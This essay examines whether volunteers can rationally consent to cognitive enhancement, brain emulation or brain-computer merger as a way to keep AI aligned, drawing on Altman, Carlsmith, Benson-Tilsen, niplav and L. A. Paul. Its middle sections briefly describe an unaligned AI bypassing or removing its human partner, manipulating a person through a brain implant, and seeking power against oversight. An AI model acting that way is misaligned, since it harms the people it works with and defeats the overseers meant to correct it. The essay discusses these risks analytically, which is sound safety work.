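# Can People Rationally Consent to Cognitive Enhancement or Merger with AI as a Way to Keep AI Aligned?

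## What is being proposed, and what a person would be agreeing to

Cognitive enhancement and merger with artificial intelligence are two proposed responses to the alignment problem, which is how to make a powerful AI system pursue goals that humans hold or would endorse. The problem arises because developers train a system on examples and on rewards for good answers instead of writing out its goals by hand, and the training leaves behind tendencies that nobody has listed or can fully read. A system may do well on every test its developers think of and then behave differently in a situation they did not foresee. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but if the system were a superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, people might not notice the error or might be unable to undo it.

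The proposals discussed here would change humans, whereas most alignment research works on the AI. Humans already hold human values, more or less, so it might be safer to make humans more capable, or to join them to AI, than to build a very capable AI and try to teach it those values. But somebody would have to volunteer, and they would be using their brain to decide whether to let others alter it.

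### Three ways of changing the human side

The most conservative proposal is human intelligence amplification: raising the problem-solving ability of living or future humans by biological or technical means, without replacing the brain. Drugs, electrical stimulation and gene editing all belong here, and so does choosing among embryos for genetic variants that go with higher intelligence. What comes out is still a person with a human brain. (With embryos, that person never agreed to anything; the parents did.)

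Merger goes further than enhancement, joining a human brain to an AI system so closely that the two think or act as one agent. The usual proposal is to use a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. A pilot and an autopilot also fly a plane together, but a switch passes control between them, and investigators can ask afterwards which one was flying. A full merger would have no such switch, and there might be no answer to the question of which part had formed an intention.

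In whole brain emulation, technicians would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, build a working model from the scan, and run the model as software. The scan might well destroy the original brain. Gradual replacement is a variant meant to avoid that abrupt break. Artificial parts would take over the work of neurons a few at a time, with the person awake throughout, until no living brain tissue remained. Nobody has done either procedure on a human being.

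Enhanced people could then help make AI safe in two different ways. Cleverer researchers could solve the alignment problem for machines, or do so much of the world's science that there was less need for superhuman AI. Alternatively, enhanced, merged or emulated people might themselves become the superintelligence that everyone else trusts.

These roles differ in how much depends on the enhanced person's values staying stable. A mathematician who has become somewhat quicker still publishes proofs that colleagues can check. If her priorities shift after the treatment, the damage is limited because she is one researcher among many. If nobody can follow the reasoning of an emulated person running at a thousand times human speed, her values would have to stay stable through an increase in ability as large as the one that makes people afraid of AI. Only volunteers for the first role could foresee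 the extent of what they were agreeing to.

### Who proposes merger, and why

The best-known statement comes from *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post by Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so humans should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The alternative he described was that humanity becomes "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fades out. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and is no longer needed once the operating system takes over.

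This argument explains why someone would want a single team, but not how joining a brain to a machine would make either part care about anybody. Altman also thought the merger was already under way and would be gradual. This was one of his guesses about why people had stopped using the word "singularity", which suggests a single moment. But in July 2026 he said that humanity is now in the singularity, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* (2026).

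Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. The philosophers Alexandre Erler and Vincent Müller summarize his reasoning in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (2025): progress in AI threatens to make humans obsolete unless they augment themselves radically by merging with it. They add that the details of how this would happen are much less clear. More recently, Musk has said that implants could become an important way to speed up communication between people and AI systems, according to Akhbarona's *ماسك* (2026), a Moroccan report from October. In June he reportedly promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities" (The News International, *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities*, 2026).

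Musk has also used the bootloader image, and for years he meant it as a warning. In October 2026 he recast it, suggesting that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still voices concern about AI safety (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence*, 2026). In 2017 Altman offered a merge as a way to avoid humanity serving as a bootloader, an outcome Musk can now describe as a kind of success.

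Ray Kurzweil, the AI scientist who popularized the singularity, gives growth as a third reason. He said at an event in September 2026 that humans exist to push into new territory and "expand who we are" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, Fortune). He thinks the smartphone slows people's access to AI, and he wants to merge AI with the brain.

Of these three cases, only Altman's is directly about alignment. A faster connection to an AI system does not by itself determine the system's goals, and a person may expand in any number of directions. Each of the three men also now has a position in a company that hopes to sell the device, which matters when weighing their advice.

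### Where the devices stand in late 2026

Neuralink is the furthest along of the three companies. A surgeon removes a disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons. When the user tries to move, software translates these signals into commands that move a cursor. The company had 21 participants in January 2026. By November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of late-stage study a company uses to support a request to sell a device. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman's Newsweek report on that decision, notes that the implant is still investigational and does not cure paralysis or restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

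Neuralink reported that several participants had exceeded the roughly 8 to 10 bits per second that people without paralysis reach with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That is remarkable for someone who cannot move their hands, but it is still about the speed of a mouse. Academic teams have also used implants to restore speech. The NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* draws on a June 2026 paper in Nature Medicine about long-term, independent use of an implant for both speech and cursor control. *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) covers Musk's plans for Blindsight, a Neuralink implant for blind people, alongside Telepathy, the company's existing cursor device. An implant for sight has to send signals into the brain, whereas Telepathy only reads them.

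Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup, is named after the idea of merging with AI. It launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity" and says that OpenAI is participating in the round, but not how much it invested. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* also notes that the size of OpenAI's share is unknown. OpenAI justified the investment by saying the technology would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, and did not mention alignment.

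Merge Labs wants to read brain activity with ultrasound. Electrodes in the most aggressive current implants go only a few millimeters into the brain and detect only the neurons next to them, while ultrasound can reach many centimeters down. Ultrasound alone gives a weaker reading, so the company wants to add proteins that attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, based on interviews with the founders, presumes that a gene therapy would have to carry the proteins into the brain. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, one of the founders, expects the work to take many years.

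Subsense, which Kurzweil has joined as an adviser, is at an earlier stage. Under its plan, users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose and wear a cap of magnetic coils that would steer the particles so they could stimulate neurons or read from them. Oreskovic reports $27 million in funding, some experiments on mice, and a non-working mock-up of the cap.

### From moving a cursor to sharing a thought

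Neuralink's implant sends signals from the brain to outside software, which interprets them. The device sends nothing back into the brain, and the patient gets information from the software only by looking at a screen. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story about Neuralink's first patient, Vance writes that the implant would have AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the device does.

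Coverage is one part of the gap. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that a device with 1,000 electrodes captures at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph is developing a competing technology and so has an incentive to stress this, but the underlying point is not in dispute. A small patch of motor cortex is enough to control a cursor because the signals for hand movement are concentrated there, whereas thoughts are spread across the whole brain.

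Even with a better scanner, researchers would still have to work out what the signals mean. Engineers calibrate a cursor decoder by showing the user a target, asking the user to try to reach it, and matching the neural pattern to the attempt. They calibrate speech decoders in a similar way, using known sentences. Researchers who reconstructed pictures from scans of people's brain activity also had the original pictures to compare with. Nobody has a comparable reference for a half-formed doubt or for how much a person cares about strangers. Yet a merger would have to transmit such things in both directions, fast enough for the person and the AI system to form intentions together, if it were to keep the system's goals tied to the person's. Current devices give a person a new way to send instructions, and an AI system can misunderstand or disregard instructions sent through an implant just as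 it can typed ones.

### Why using a chatbot is not merger

Altman's definition is looser than this. He wrote that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". By that standard, hundreds of millions of people have already started merging, and it is mostly too late to ask for consent beforehand.

Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements, which change how a person functions, from mere tools, which help produce a result without doing so. A calculator, for example, does the multiplication so that its owner doesn't have to. They use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider category of anything that improves mental performance, whether or not it alters the person. A chatbot belongs in this wider category. An implant that lets someone move a cursor by thought is a partial enhancement on their account, because unenhanced people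 cannot control a machine that way. It is still far from merger, since altering a person's abilities is different from forming a single agent with them.

The main philosophical objection to drawing the line at the skull is the extended mind thesis, which holds that an outside object can become part of someone's mind. Andy Clark, one of its originators, requires that the object be reliably available and regularly used, that its owner more or less automatically endorse what it supplies, and that the information be easy to access when needed. A devoted chatbot user with a phone could meet all of these conditions. Erler and Müller treat the thesis as controversial. Even if it is true, the condition about automatic endorsement should worry anyone who hopes that merger will keep AI aligned, because a user who accepts whatever the system supplies no longer acts as a check on it. The chatbot also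 keeps whatever goals its developer's training gave it and serves many other people at the same time, so for the purposes of alignment, it and the user are still two parties.

### Consent and rational choice

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, understanding what is relevant to the decision. Everyday agreements often don't meet this standard. Erler and Müller cite surveys in which more than 90% of internet users had agreed to terms of service they had not read.

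Rationality is a separate standard. In the usual theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose a paralyzed patient puts the value of a working implant at 10, the value of an infection followed by removal at −20, and the value of staying as she is at 0. If the surgery succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in infection, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20), or 7, and she should have it. (The numbers are invented.)

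A choice can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Someone who hands a wallet to an armed robber is choosing rationally but not consenting. A competent adult who refuses a good treatment for a silly reason may be choosing badly, but the refusal is still valid.

The patient in the example can meet both standards. Her surgeon can describe the risks of an invasive implant, which include bleeding, infection, scarring and brain damage, and can show her what earlier participants do with theirs. She can imagine using a computer again because she used to use one. Because the device only reads from her motor cortex, she can expect to judge the result by much the same preferences that led her to sign. A volunteer for merger would have no earlier participants to ask. She might be unable to say what the outcome would be like, and so unable to assign values to the u's in the formula. The procedure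 might also change the preferences she would have used to assign them.

### What "preserving values" could mean

People who favor these proposals hope that the change will preserve human values. This can mean that the same person survives, that the same values persist in whoever or whatever holds them afterwards, or that the values change only in ways the earlier person would endorse.

A person can survive without keeping the same values, and this happens even without technology. A woman who joins a cult at thirty is the same person at forty, with the same childhood memories and debts, but she may want nothing that she used to want. Values can also outlast the person who held them, as when the founder of a charity dies and a successor runs it for exactly the same ends. Philosophers disagree about whether an accurate brain emulation made by a destructive scan would be another such case, with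 the patient dead and every value preserved, or whether the patient would survive as the emulation.

Endorsed change covers what most people would call growing up. A man who learns how farm animals live and stops eating meat has changed what he cares about, but his earlier self might well have accepted the reasons if someone had explained them. Value drift, by contrast, is a change in what an agent ultimately cares about that the agent did not choose and would not have endorsed beforehand.

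The volunteer and the rest of the world may want different things. The volunteer has an obvious stake in still existing after the procedure. If the world is relying on her as its trusted superintelligence, it needs her values to stay decent, and her survival does not guarantee that. It is also unclear whether the world should want her present values fixed, since her prejudices would persist along with her kindness and would have far more power behind them. Endorsed change is therefore the most attractive of the three aims, but also the hardest to check. Beforehand, the volunteer may not understand the new values well enough to say whether she would accept them, and whoever answers afterwards will already hold them.

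## Would starting from a human mind keep human values?

People who want to enhance humans for the sake of AI safety start from the problem that nobody has written down what humans value in a form that a very capable system could safely follow to the letter. A system told to make people happy might drug them, and a rule against drugging would still leave bad results that nobody had thought of. Training a system on examples avoids the need to write such rules, but nobody can fully interpret what the system has learned. An ordinary adult already understands that making people happy doesn't mean drugging them, and she wouldn't want to drug them anyway. She got this understanding and these motives from her genes and her childhood. If somebody could greatly increase her abilities without changing her motives, the result would be a very capable mind with human values, and no engineer would have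 had to specify those values.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea "augmentation" in *Superintelligence* (2014), which means taking a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it smarter. He listed it as one of four ways to choose a superintelligence's goals. In the other three, designers write its goals or rules directly, limit it to modest goals, or tell it to work out what humans would want on reflection. He thought augmentation would look more attractive the more people despaired of the alternatives. But he warned that human motivation is an evolved, messy system that nobody understands well, and that it might not survive an enormous increase in intelligence.

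The argument therefore holds only if the procedure leaves the person's motives unchanged and ordinary human motives are good enough for someone with that much ability.

### Smarter people first, then aligned AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, wants enhanced people to do alignment research. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, he and his colleague Nate Soares believe that humanity should pursue enhancement, for example by uploading (whole brain emulation), rather than attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. The aim is "having smarter (trans)humans figure out alignment". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who quotes the update in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), understands MIRI's leaders to want a global pause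 on advanced AI before enhanced researchers take up the problem.

Of the two roles an enhanced person could play, the researcher's is less demanding, since colleagues can check a researcher's proofs. But the example here is uploading, which makes the role more demanding again. An uploaded researcher could run fast and in many copies, and a thousand fast copies of a brilliant person are hard to distinguish from the superintelligence they were supposed to make safe.

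In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith treats what he calls "enhanced human labor" as a fallback. Unaided humans might work out how to build a safe superintelligence. He thinks it more likely that they could first build AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts, and then use those systems to work out the rest. If neither plan can work, people could decide never to build superintelligence, or they could turn to enhanced humans. Building the AI researchers would require at least some success at giving AI human-like values, whereas enhanced humans might have such values by default.

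He has doubts about "by default", most of them in his footnotes. He counts a brain emulation as enhanced human labor only if it preserves human motives; otherwise, he classes it as AI. Enhanced human labor therefore has human motives by definition, but it is uncertain whether any given procedure would produce it. An emulation would also have to keep those motives over time. Developers might even find it easier to shape an AI system's motives than to get an emulation's right, because they put much more deliberate effort into shaping the AI.

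Carlsmith also doubts that human motives are enough. The standard reason to expect a powerful AI system to seek power is that power helps with almost any goal, including human ones. He thinks people are mostly comfortable living among other people largely because society limits what any one person can do. History does not show that humans routinely turn down the chance to take over when they are likely to succeed. Humans also aren't very "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or shut them down. A developer can at least try to train that willingness into an AI system, but few people would accept it for themselves, and it would be an ugly thing to ask of a volunteer.

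The best reply is that enhanced researchers with ordinary bodies would still face those limits. They would work at human speed, in numbers other people could count, and with colleagues nearly as clever as they were. This is a decent reply for people with edited genes, but it does not cover emulations. How safe it is to start from a human therefore depends a good deal on the method.

### Which methods stay closest to a human mind

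The most detailed comparison comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and writes online as tsvibt. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) opens with a summary table of what he stresses are "made-up numbers". The numbers are one informed advocate's guesses. His reasons are more useful because readers can check them.

He thinks that guiding the world through the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human thinking, will require solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in time. He therefore wants many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above average. On an IQ test, that is 105 points above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would be expected to reach.

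Benson-Tilsen considers the risk of value drift much higher for emulation than for the other methods. The structures beneath the cortex have a lot to do with what a person values, and their physiology is more varied than the cortex's, so modeling them accurately would take much more work. Scientists also know little about the slow processes in neurons, those lasting more than about five seconds, which he thinks are necessary for the kind of thinking that matters. Builders would fill the gaps in their knowledge by trial and error. A team that tested its emulation on mathematics problems could keep improving the score without learning whether the emulation had kept the original person's values, such as love for their children.

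He describes emulation as going from zero to one, because the builders have to make a working mind before they can improve it. The gene-based methods begin with an ordinary human brain. Researchers compare the DNA of large numbers of people, find variants associated with higher intelligence, and either edit them into an adult's brain cells or produce a baby from a cell that has many of them. They don't need to know what the variants do. A baby produced this way would still have a human body, grow a brain in the usual way, and learn what matters from parents and other children, so it would have everything that normally gives people human values.

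He works out the possible gain as follows. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait, and existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and trait is the square root of the share explained. He rounds that share down to one ninth, so a genome whose score is 10 standard deviations higher should raise the trait by about a third as much:

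10 × √(1/9) ≈ 3.3 standard deviations ≈ 50 IQ points

That would take an average child to the level of a very gifted one, but it is less than half of the seven standard deviations he wants. The calculation also assumes that the relationship holds far outside the range anyone has observed. People with ordinary human motives have carried each of the variants, but no living person has had nearly all of them at once.

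Benson-Tilsen himself raises a reason for caution, which he calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably would have made people reproduce less. He thinks there are exceptions. Some drawbacks, such as a brain that needs more food, no longer matter, and people may value things that didn't help their ancestors reproduce. But some drawbacks might affect character, and a score built to predict IQ would not reveal them.

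Benson-Tilsen calls engineering embryos "the way that will work", but it is the only method whose subjects cannot consent beforehand. Adults could consent to having their brain cells edited, but he thinks the gain would be at most two or three standard deviations, even optimistically, because many genes have already had their effect by adulthood and many cells would not receive the edits. He dismisses ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce" because nobody knows how to write software that usefully aids thinking. He is more interested in connecting brain areas to each other, or one brain to another. But current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, he thinks a major effect would probably take over a million, and electrodes kill more neurons than they record. That leaves emulation as the most powerful option for a consenting adult, but he also thinks it is the most likely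 to change her values.

### Whether more intelligence would help

Suppose a method works and leaves people's motives alone. More intelligence could still make things worse, since clever people also build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of this, first in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) and then in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk, here the risk that AGI wipes out humanity.)

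His main argument in favor is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. He thinks the same is true of AGI, and that there may be no second attempt. Smarter people could also cure diseases and invent things themselves, which would leave less reason to build AGI. And AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from a large group of people obviously smarter than themselves.

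He also uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 as a check on bias toward the status quo. Under the test, anyone who thinks that both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad should explain why the present level is best. Benson-Tilsen argues that making humanity less smart would not reduce the risk from AI, and it isn't plausible that the current level is exactly right, so making humanity smarter would probably reduce the risk. He adds that this is "not actually a proof". The original test only shifts the burden of explanation to people who defend the present level, and they may be able to meet it.

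He tries to meet it himself in the second essay. Laws, institutions and habits have adapted to people as they are now. If some people quickly became much smarter, society might be worse at persuading them, noticing their mistakes or holding them to its rules, and the systems that restrain dangerous research could weaken. That would be a specific reason to think the present level of intelligence is safer than a higher one. But it is mostly a reason to enhance people slowly, since institutions can adapt to gradual change.

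His more serious worry is about which research speeds up. Say that alignment needs A more years of work at the present rate, and that AGI needs C more years. If enhancement makes alignment research a times faster and AGI research c times faster, alignment finishes first only if

A/a < C/c, or in other words a/c > A/C

Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs 40 years of research and AGI needs 20. To be solved first, alignment research would have to speed up more than twice as much as AGI research. If both doubled in speed, AGI would take 10 years and alignment 20, so AGI would still come first, and 10 years sooner than it otherwise would have.

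Benson-Tilsen gives reasons why alignment might gain less from extra brainpower than AI capabilities research would. Many capabilities researchers can work at once, trying ideas on existing systems, seeing whether they work and combining them. Progress in alignment often consists of showing that a whole class of solutions fails, so a newcomer has to learn all the known obstacles before doing anything useful. He infers that alignment would benefit mainly from a few extremely smart people, while capabilities research would also benefit from a large number of somewhat smarter ones. If he is right, the mild enhancements that adults could have soonest may be the least useful for safety and could even do harm. He doesn't accept many of the essay's arguments, but he says that some of them give him real pause.

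The last argument on his list is that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if it also had an adult's self-control, but the result would be a disaster if it didn't. He counts wisdom and good judgment as part of intelligence in principle, but admits that in practice enhancers would raise whatever they could measure, which means IQ.

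He had already replied in the first essay that judgment and wisdom are also difficult mental tasks, and that even values depend on understanding. This is true to some extent, since a person who can't follow an argument about animal suffering can't be persuaded by it. But people can also understand an argument and not care. One commenter on the second essay, assuming an IQ of 145, estimated that about 11 million people are smarter still (later corrected to about 7.5 million), and observed that almost none of them are working on the risk from AI, even now. This is only an anecdote, and most of those people have jobs, families and other problems to work on. Still, it counts against the idea that raising IQ reliably makes people prioritize what Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen think they should. In the exchange that followed, Benson-Tilsen called this probably his most important remaining uncertainty.

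### Joining a person to an AI system

Merger raises a different problem, because the AI system has its own goals. In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long divided the ways brain-computer interfaces might help with alignment into enhancement, merge and alignment aid. As an alignment aid, the interface only supplies data. For example, a person who rates an AI system's answers could wear a device that records her reactions, and developers could train the system on those as well as on her ratings. This would require only a device that reads from the brain, and it would be much less demanding for the volunteer than enhancement or merger. She would only be providing training data for an ordinary alignment method, so the question of whether her mind survives enhancement would not come up.

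The pseudonymous writer niplav took up Long's division in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), which tries to collect the arguments on both sides. niplav looked for a clear public explanation of how a merge would make AI safe, but the closest they found was a 2017 article by the blogger Tim Urban, based on interviews with Musk. In Musk's picture, the AI becomes another layer of the mind. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry" (the limbic system is the brain structures involved in emotion and drives). Similarly, a merged person would experience the AI's ideas as her own, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being undecided.

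niplav replies that the limbic system is not a more intelligent agent with different goals from the rest of the brain, which is what an unaligned AI system would be. The feeling of ownership could also make matters worse, because a person who takes the system's bad advice for one of her own thoughts has lost her best reason to question it.

According to niplav, most merger proposals would only speed up interaction between a person and an AI system. A person could use a keyboard to do almost anything she could do to the system through an implant, such as rating its behavior or inspecting its workings. If the implant made her twice as good at supervising the system, that advantage would disappear once the system became twice as capable. If no kind of interaction makes a system safe, faster interaction won't either. An unaligned system would also have a reason to remove or bypass the human,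 because she could interfere with its goals. niplav concludes that a merger helps only if the AI system is already aligned or does not pursue a goal as far as it can.

That last exception leaves room for the best reply, which uses a possibility that niplav also lists. Engineers could work out which parts of an AI system are most likely to go wrong, such as the part that makes long-term plans, and have a human do that job instead. The AI would handle short tasks, and no part of it would have long-term goals for the human to obstruct. This would tie the system's direction to a person's values, and it might not need a very fast connection. But the engineers would have to find the planning part, remove it and make sure that the rest did not start planning for itself. All of that is alignment research on the AI, and if it succeeded, the human could make the plans without merging with the AI.

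Speed is a further problem. Once an AI system becomes stronger than its human partner, the human limits what the pair can do, because she thinks more slowly and somebody has to translate the system's increasingly unfamiliar ideas into ones she can use. Companies that left the human out would then have better products. A merged person might remain part of the pair but have no real influence over what it did.

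One could defend merger by saying that a person can stay in charge without doing the thinking herself, but this holds only as long as she can recognize a problem in the AI's work. Carlsmith makes a similar point about automated research, where the AI systems could keep working while humans review the results and step in only when they see a problem. A company's directors can likewise fire the chief executive even though they don't write the company's software. But if the merged person can't follow the AI's work, she will approve it anyway, and a faster connection will only lead her to approve more of it.

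niplav also points out that an implant able to write to the brain would give an unaligned system a new way to control the person. Humans have long experience of resisting manipulation through speech, and none of resisting it at the level of neurons. A device that only reads would avoid most of this danger, but it would not produce two parts thinking as one. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, came away slightly more optimistic about brain-computer interfaces than before and still thought other kinds of alignment research were much better bets. These arguments treat AI systems as maximizers, which push a single goal as far as it will go. They are less decisive against a system with limited aims, but somebody would first have to make sure that its aims were limited.

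### Whether there is time

Even if enhancement would work, it may arrive too late. In the comments under his January 2026 essay, Benson-Tilsen guessed that with roughly $200 million to $1 billion, researchers could have strong gene-based enhancement technically ready within 5 or 10 years. The first children would then turn 18 between about 2049 and 2054, and they would still have to learn the field. Another commenter guessed 50 years, arguing that a lightly modified generation should reach adulthood in good health before anybody tries larger changes, a test that the faster schedule leaves out.

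Meanwhile, AI progress has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied progress at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It estimated that AI's own contribution to the research might account for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. But the finding of acceleration agrees with Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*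 (2026), an April report that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures across the field.

If AI progress continued at twice the earlier rate, the 23 to 28 years that the first enhanced children need would bring as much progress as 46 to 56 years at the earlier rate. METR did not forecast this, and the rate could fall or keep rising. But the comparison shows why a plan that seemed slow in 2023 now seems much slower.

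Benson-Tilsen answers that nobody knows when AGI will come, so some people should prepare for a late arrival. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gave it a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40% to 45% chance of arriving in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He thought nobody would solve alignment in time if AGI came within five years, so people who couldn't help in that case should work on something that might help later. If all funders back only the most urgent projects, none will pay for one that takes 30 years, even if they agree it's worth doing. And if only enhanced people can solve alignment, having them a year sooner is worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year.

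He has continued to defend this position. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a debate with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, he argued that AGI within 10 years is not extremely likely. In his January 2026 essay, he assumes a substantial chance both that AGI arrives within 10 years and that it takes many decades. Ord, who independently reached a partly similar view, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

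The argument for funding slow projects holds up well, since it requires only a reasonable chance that AGI arrives late. The 2023 forecast is less convincing now. It assumed that AGI still requires several major ideas, that only a few great thinkers can supply them, and that extra money can't speed those thinkers up much. If AI systems now do a meaningful share of AI research, they may be able to supply some of those ideas. METR's findings don't settle this, because its measurements cover well-specified tasks, and it reported that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training work independently. But "more than a decade" is also too short for the gene-based plan, which needs more than two decades.

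Pausing AI development would also provide time for enhancement, which is why Yudkowsky proposes a pause first. Carlsmith thinks most forms of enhancement would need one too, because they are slow to develop and enhanced people would still think at biological speed. Emulation is the only form he knows of that avoids the speed limit, and AI might help scientists develop it sooner. He expects that even emulation would need significant restraint on AI development, and he considers it unwise to count on either plan. Without a long pause, only people who are already adults could be enhanced in time. They could consent, but they would be choosing between methods that Benson-Tilsen expects to do little and an emulation that he thinks might not share their values.

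## Can it be rational to choose a mind you cannot imagine having?

The paralyzed patient considering a cursor implant can remember using a computer, but an adult considering becoming an emulation, or becoming far more intelligent than anybody alive, has no comparable memory. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people in this position cannot complete the usual expected utility calculation. Her main real-life example is the decision to have a first child, but the book opens with a case that is closer to enhancement.

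In that opening chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, a person is offered one painless bite that would make her immortal and very strong, with senses no human has. Her friends have all accepted. They love their new lives, but tell her they can't explain why to a mere human. She will never get a second chance. Paul asks how she could possibly make an informed choice.

### Why the calculation stops

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that a person needs at least rough values for the possible outcomes of a choice to calculate its expected utility. If she cares about what an outcome would be like for her, she normally estimates its value by imagining herself living it. According to Paul, she can do this only if she has already had an experience of that kind.

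To show why, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything that science can teach about color. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns something new, which is what red looks like. Paul adds that Mary couldn't have known beforehand whether seeing red would delight or terrify her, or how strongly. A volunteer for radical enhancement would be in the same position, and her sum would have a gap in it:

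EU(enhance) = p(success) × ? + p(failure) × u(failure)

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is a trivial example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul describes how the first kind of change can produce the second. Once a new mother knows what it is like to love her child, she starts to care about different things. The difficult choices involve experiences that are transformative in both ways, because the stakes are high and the person choosing doesn't yet have the preferences she will live with afterward.

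Paul thinks some obvious ways of filling in the missing value don't work. The volunteer could guess, but she would have no evidence for her guess, even if it turned out to be right. A cautious rule, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires her to know how bad the worst outcome is. Splitting the outcome into "I love it" and "I hate it" doesn't help, because she would still need to know how much she would love or hate it.

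Paul's argument applies equally to refusing. Someone who stays childless because she imagines that parenthood would make her miserable doesn't know what it would be like either, and neither does someone who turns down emulation because it would surely feel hollow. Paul is therefore objecting to deciding about enhancement by imagining how it would feel, not to enhancement itself.

As early as 2012, in the abstract of *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, Paul objected only to the ordinary belief that people can make such choices rationally by imagining the result. She wrote that decision theory can handle the problem if people change how they decide. It also matters whether rationality covers a person's reasoning or only her choice. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, imagines a man who takes an umbrella on a wet day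 only because he wants to dress like Mary Poppins. Some decision theorists would call the choice rational because taking the umbrella maximizes his expected utility. By that standard, a volunteer could choose enhancement rationally by accident, but the standard would not help her decide.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that the volunteer base her choice on whether she wants to discover what enhanced life is like, however it turns out. She may know this even though she can't know whether that life would be good. Paul calls the value of such discovery the value of revelation. The volunteer can rationally accept if she cares enough about discovery, and rationally refuse if she would rather keep her present life. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, puts less weight on the experience and more on the self. On this view, a person who accepts is choosing to find out who she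 will become, and one who refuses is choosing to remain who she is, even if experts tell her she would be happier after the change.

This answer has persuaded few philosophers. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, agrees that curiosity is a good reason to try durian, a notoriously smelly fruit, when nothing else is at stake. But a man who said he went to war to find out how it felt would sound frivolous and self-absorbed, because wars can be unjust and people die in them. Most life-changing decisions also have something at stake besides the experience.

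Bykvist also questions what makes revelation valuable. If its value lies in how the discovery feels, the volunteer can't know that beforehand any more than she can know how enhanced life feels. If she wants to know what enhanced life is like, that is an ordinary desire she can weigh against prudence and morality like any other, so she doesn't need a special way of framing the decision.

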